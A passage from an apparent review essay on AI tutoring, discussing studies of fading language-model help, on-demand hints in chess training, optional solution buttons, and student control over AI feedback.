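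Removing prompts matters less if students ignore them. In a later study, *AI assistance in peer feedback provision*, only 9% of the AI's suggestions to peer reviewers led to revisions.

### Fading the help of a language model

Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, tested a language-model tutor that raises and lowers its help during a task. Each of 131 adults did three short Python tasks, such as writing a bus fare calculator, and used a different tutor for each. One tutor answered questions and wrote code on request. Another only asked questions, unless the learner gave up or stayed stuck for a long time.

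The fading tutor dealt with one decision at a time, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. It first named the decision and pointed to where the learner could find the answer. If that didn't help, it gave a specific hint, then worked through a smaller problem of the same kind. After three failed attempts to help, it made that decision for the learner. Once the learner used its help, it returned to the lightest kind. All three tutors ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

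| Average per task | Answers on request | Only asks questions | Fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, out of 5 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Frustration, out of 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote | 15.4 | 4.5 | 25.3 |
| Complete programs the tutor wrote in the chat | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

Learners reported about as much effort with the fading tutor as with the one that only asked questions, but significantly less frustration. This matters because students who find a tutor too unhelpful may switch to an ordinary chatbot. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which pupils given an AI that only asked questions at first did the minimum and later refused to use it.

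But the fading tutor also wrote more code than the tutor that answered on request. Hou and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because learners first had to deal with the decisions the code depended on. That makes sense in a course on planning programs. In a writing course, the same approach would let students decide what each paragraph should argue and have the AI write it, so they would miss much of the practice.

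The experiment did not include a later test without AI, so it can't show whether people learned more from the fading tutor. The analysis also covered only people who completed all three tasks.

Hou and colleagues examined which learner messages led the tutor to reduce its help. In only 282 of the 515 cases they analysed had the learner answered the tutor's question. In many others, the learner had pasted in a plan or some code, or said that everything was fine. The tutor later had to settle 29% of the open decisions itself when the learner's message was about the decision in question, compared with 40% when the message was about something else. Full explanations were no more reliable than short confirmations as a sign that the tutor could reduce its help.

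Hou and colleagues conclude that a tutor should reduce its help when the learner's reply addresses the right decision, however brief or detailed the reply is. This may be a good rule for getting through a task, but it is a poor way to judge mastery. A reply given just after a hint, like a correct answer given with AI help, is weak evidence of what the learner could do alone. A learner who says "it's fine" may also have stopped asking for help without having understood.

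The language-model system in *LearnAdapt Praxis* restricts help once a learner starts an independent attempt, but it does not estimate whether the learner is ready, and its developers have tested only whether the software works as intended. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports finding no earlier study of whether tutors that withhold answers adapt their help as a student stays stuck. None of these studies gradually withdrew a language model's help over several weeks and then tested students without it.

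### Who should control the help

Giving students control would avoid having to estimate their mastery, but many students ask for too much help. The strongest evidence comes from the chess experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, describes the participants as 216 chess club members, about half 18 or younger, who trained at home for 12 weeks.

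*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes software that alerted every player when a position contained an especially good move, without revealing the move. Afterwards, the program confirmed that the player had found it or showed what they had missed. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players who had a button for requesting AI help improved by 30%, while those without it improved by 64%. Players with the button asked for help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. The harm came from asking about positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Asking about very easy or very hard ones made little difference. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, so some of their disadvantage may have come from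 practising less.

Having a button that offered only a complete solution harmed more motivated players less, but it harmed stronger players no less than beginners. This is a problem for the idea that students can safely control their own help once they are good at a subject. Players might have chosen more wisely between a hint and a question, but the experiment did not test this.

Many students choose not to look at a solution when one is available. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) studied 885 students on a programming course who had an AI assistant that explained concepts but did not give code. Students could remove this restriction by pressing a "See Solution" button. Half never pressed it during the three tasks, and 14% used it on all three. Students who used it every time averaged 66 on supervised exams,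 compared with 73 for those who never did.

Weaker students had more reason to press the button, so the difference in exam results doesn't show that the button did harm. Students said they pressed it because they needed help with the problem, lacked time, had poor self-control or were curious. Their teachers had told them they could use any feature, so the figures may overstate how many would seek solutions in an ordinary week.

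Student control had mixed effects in a Chinese high school. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned physics students to three groups for five weeks. One group could report a problem and choose between hints, explanations and extra practice from an AI system. The second could also report a problem, but the system chose the kind of help. The third had no AI help. The analysis covers 266 students.

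Among the top third of students, those with full control scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on the final exam than those without AI. Among the bottom third, full control did not significantly raise scores, and it lowered autonomy, a questionnaire measure of students' ability to take charge of their own learning, by 0.38 standard deviations. When the system chose the help, neither scores nor autonomy changed significantly.

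These results don't establish that strong students should control their help and weak students should not. Strong students made almost the same gain when the system chose (0.31 standard deviations), though this was not statistically significant. Each of these groups had only about 30 students, and fewer than half of those offered the AI help used it. The fall in autonomy among weaker students is a better reason to be cautious about giving them control, because the usual argument for student control is that it builds independence.

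Students may also resent losing control. Students in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) preferred AI help that supported their own thinking and were open to an AI that intervened gradually, but they expected interruptions to have drawbacks. If a system withdraws help against students' wishes, they can open another chatbot unless they are supervised. It can also withhold help they need, as in the economics trial by Fischer and colleagues, where students did worse when they had to wait for the AI tutor.

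*Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) notes how hard it is to know when to withdraw AI help, and suggests paying more attention to students' ability to manage their own use of it. This may not be enough, because the chess players knowingly overused the help. In Darvishi and colleagues' experiment, checklists meant to help students monitor their own work also did not make up for the loss of the prompts.

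A reasonable compromise is to let students reduce their help whenever they like, but ask them to make an attempt before getting more. A student at the question stage could still request a full correction of "less buses" after trying to fix the sentence. The software would record the result as assisted and give it little weight in fading. Students would still have the final choice, but getting the full answer would be slightly less convenient than trying. None of these studies tested this approach.

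### Bringing help back after a failure

Support also has to be restored when students need it again, because they forget rules and meet harder tasks. In the knowledge-tracing example, one wrong unaided choice lowers the estimate of mastery from 0.95 to about 0.76, and a second lowers it to about 0.39. A single mistake in a good record is therefore likely to be a slip, and a question may be enough to help the student find it. Two in a row suggest that the student never fully learned the rule or has forgotten it, and a hint that shows where the mistake is or a new explanation would make more sense.

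Students who need help again may not ask for it, so the tutor should offer it. Asher and colleagues argue that the tutor should then keep guiding the student until they succeed. Because the student will have succeeded with help, they need another problem to try alone soon afterwards.

Students might never work through a difficulty themselves if help returns too readily. Hou and colleagues cite a classroom study in which closely adjusted support improved achievement only when teachers gave it infrequently. For an essay, the AI could wait until the student has finished revising a paragraph, then comment on a repeated mistake only if it is still there.
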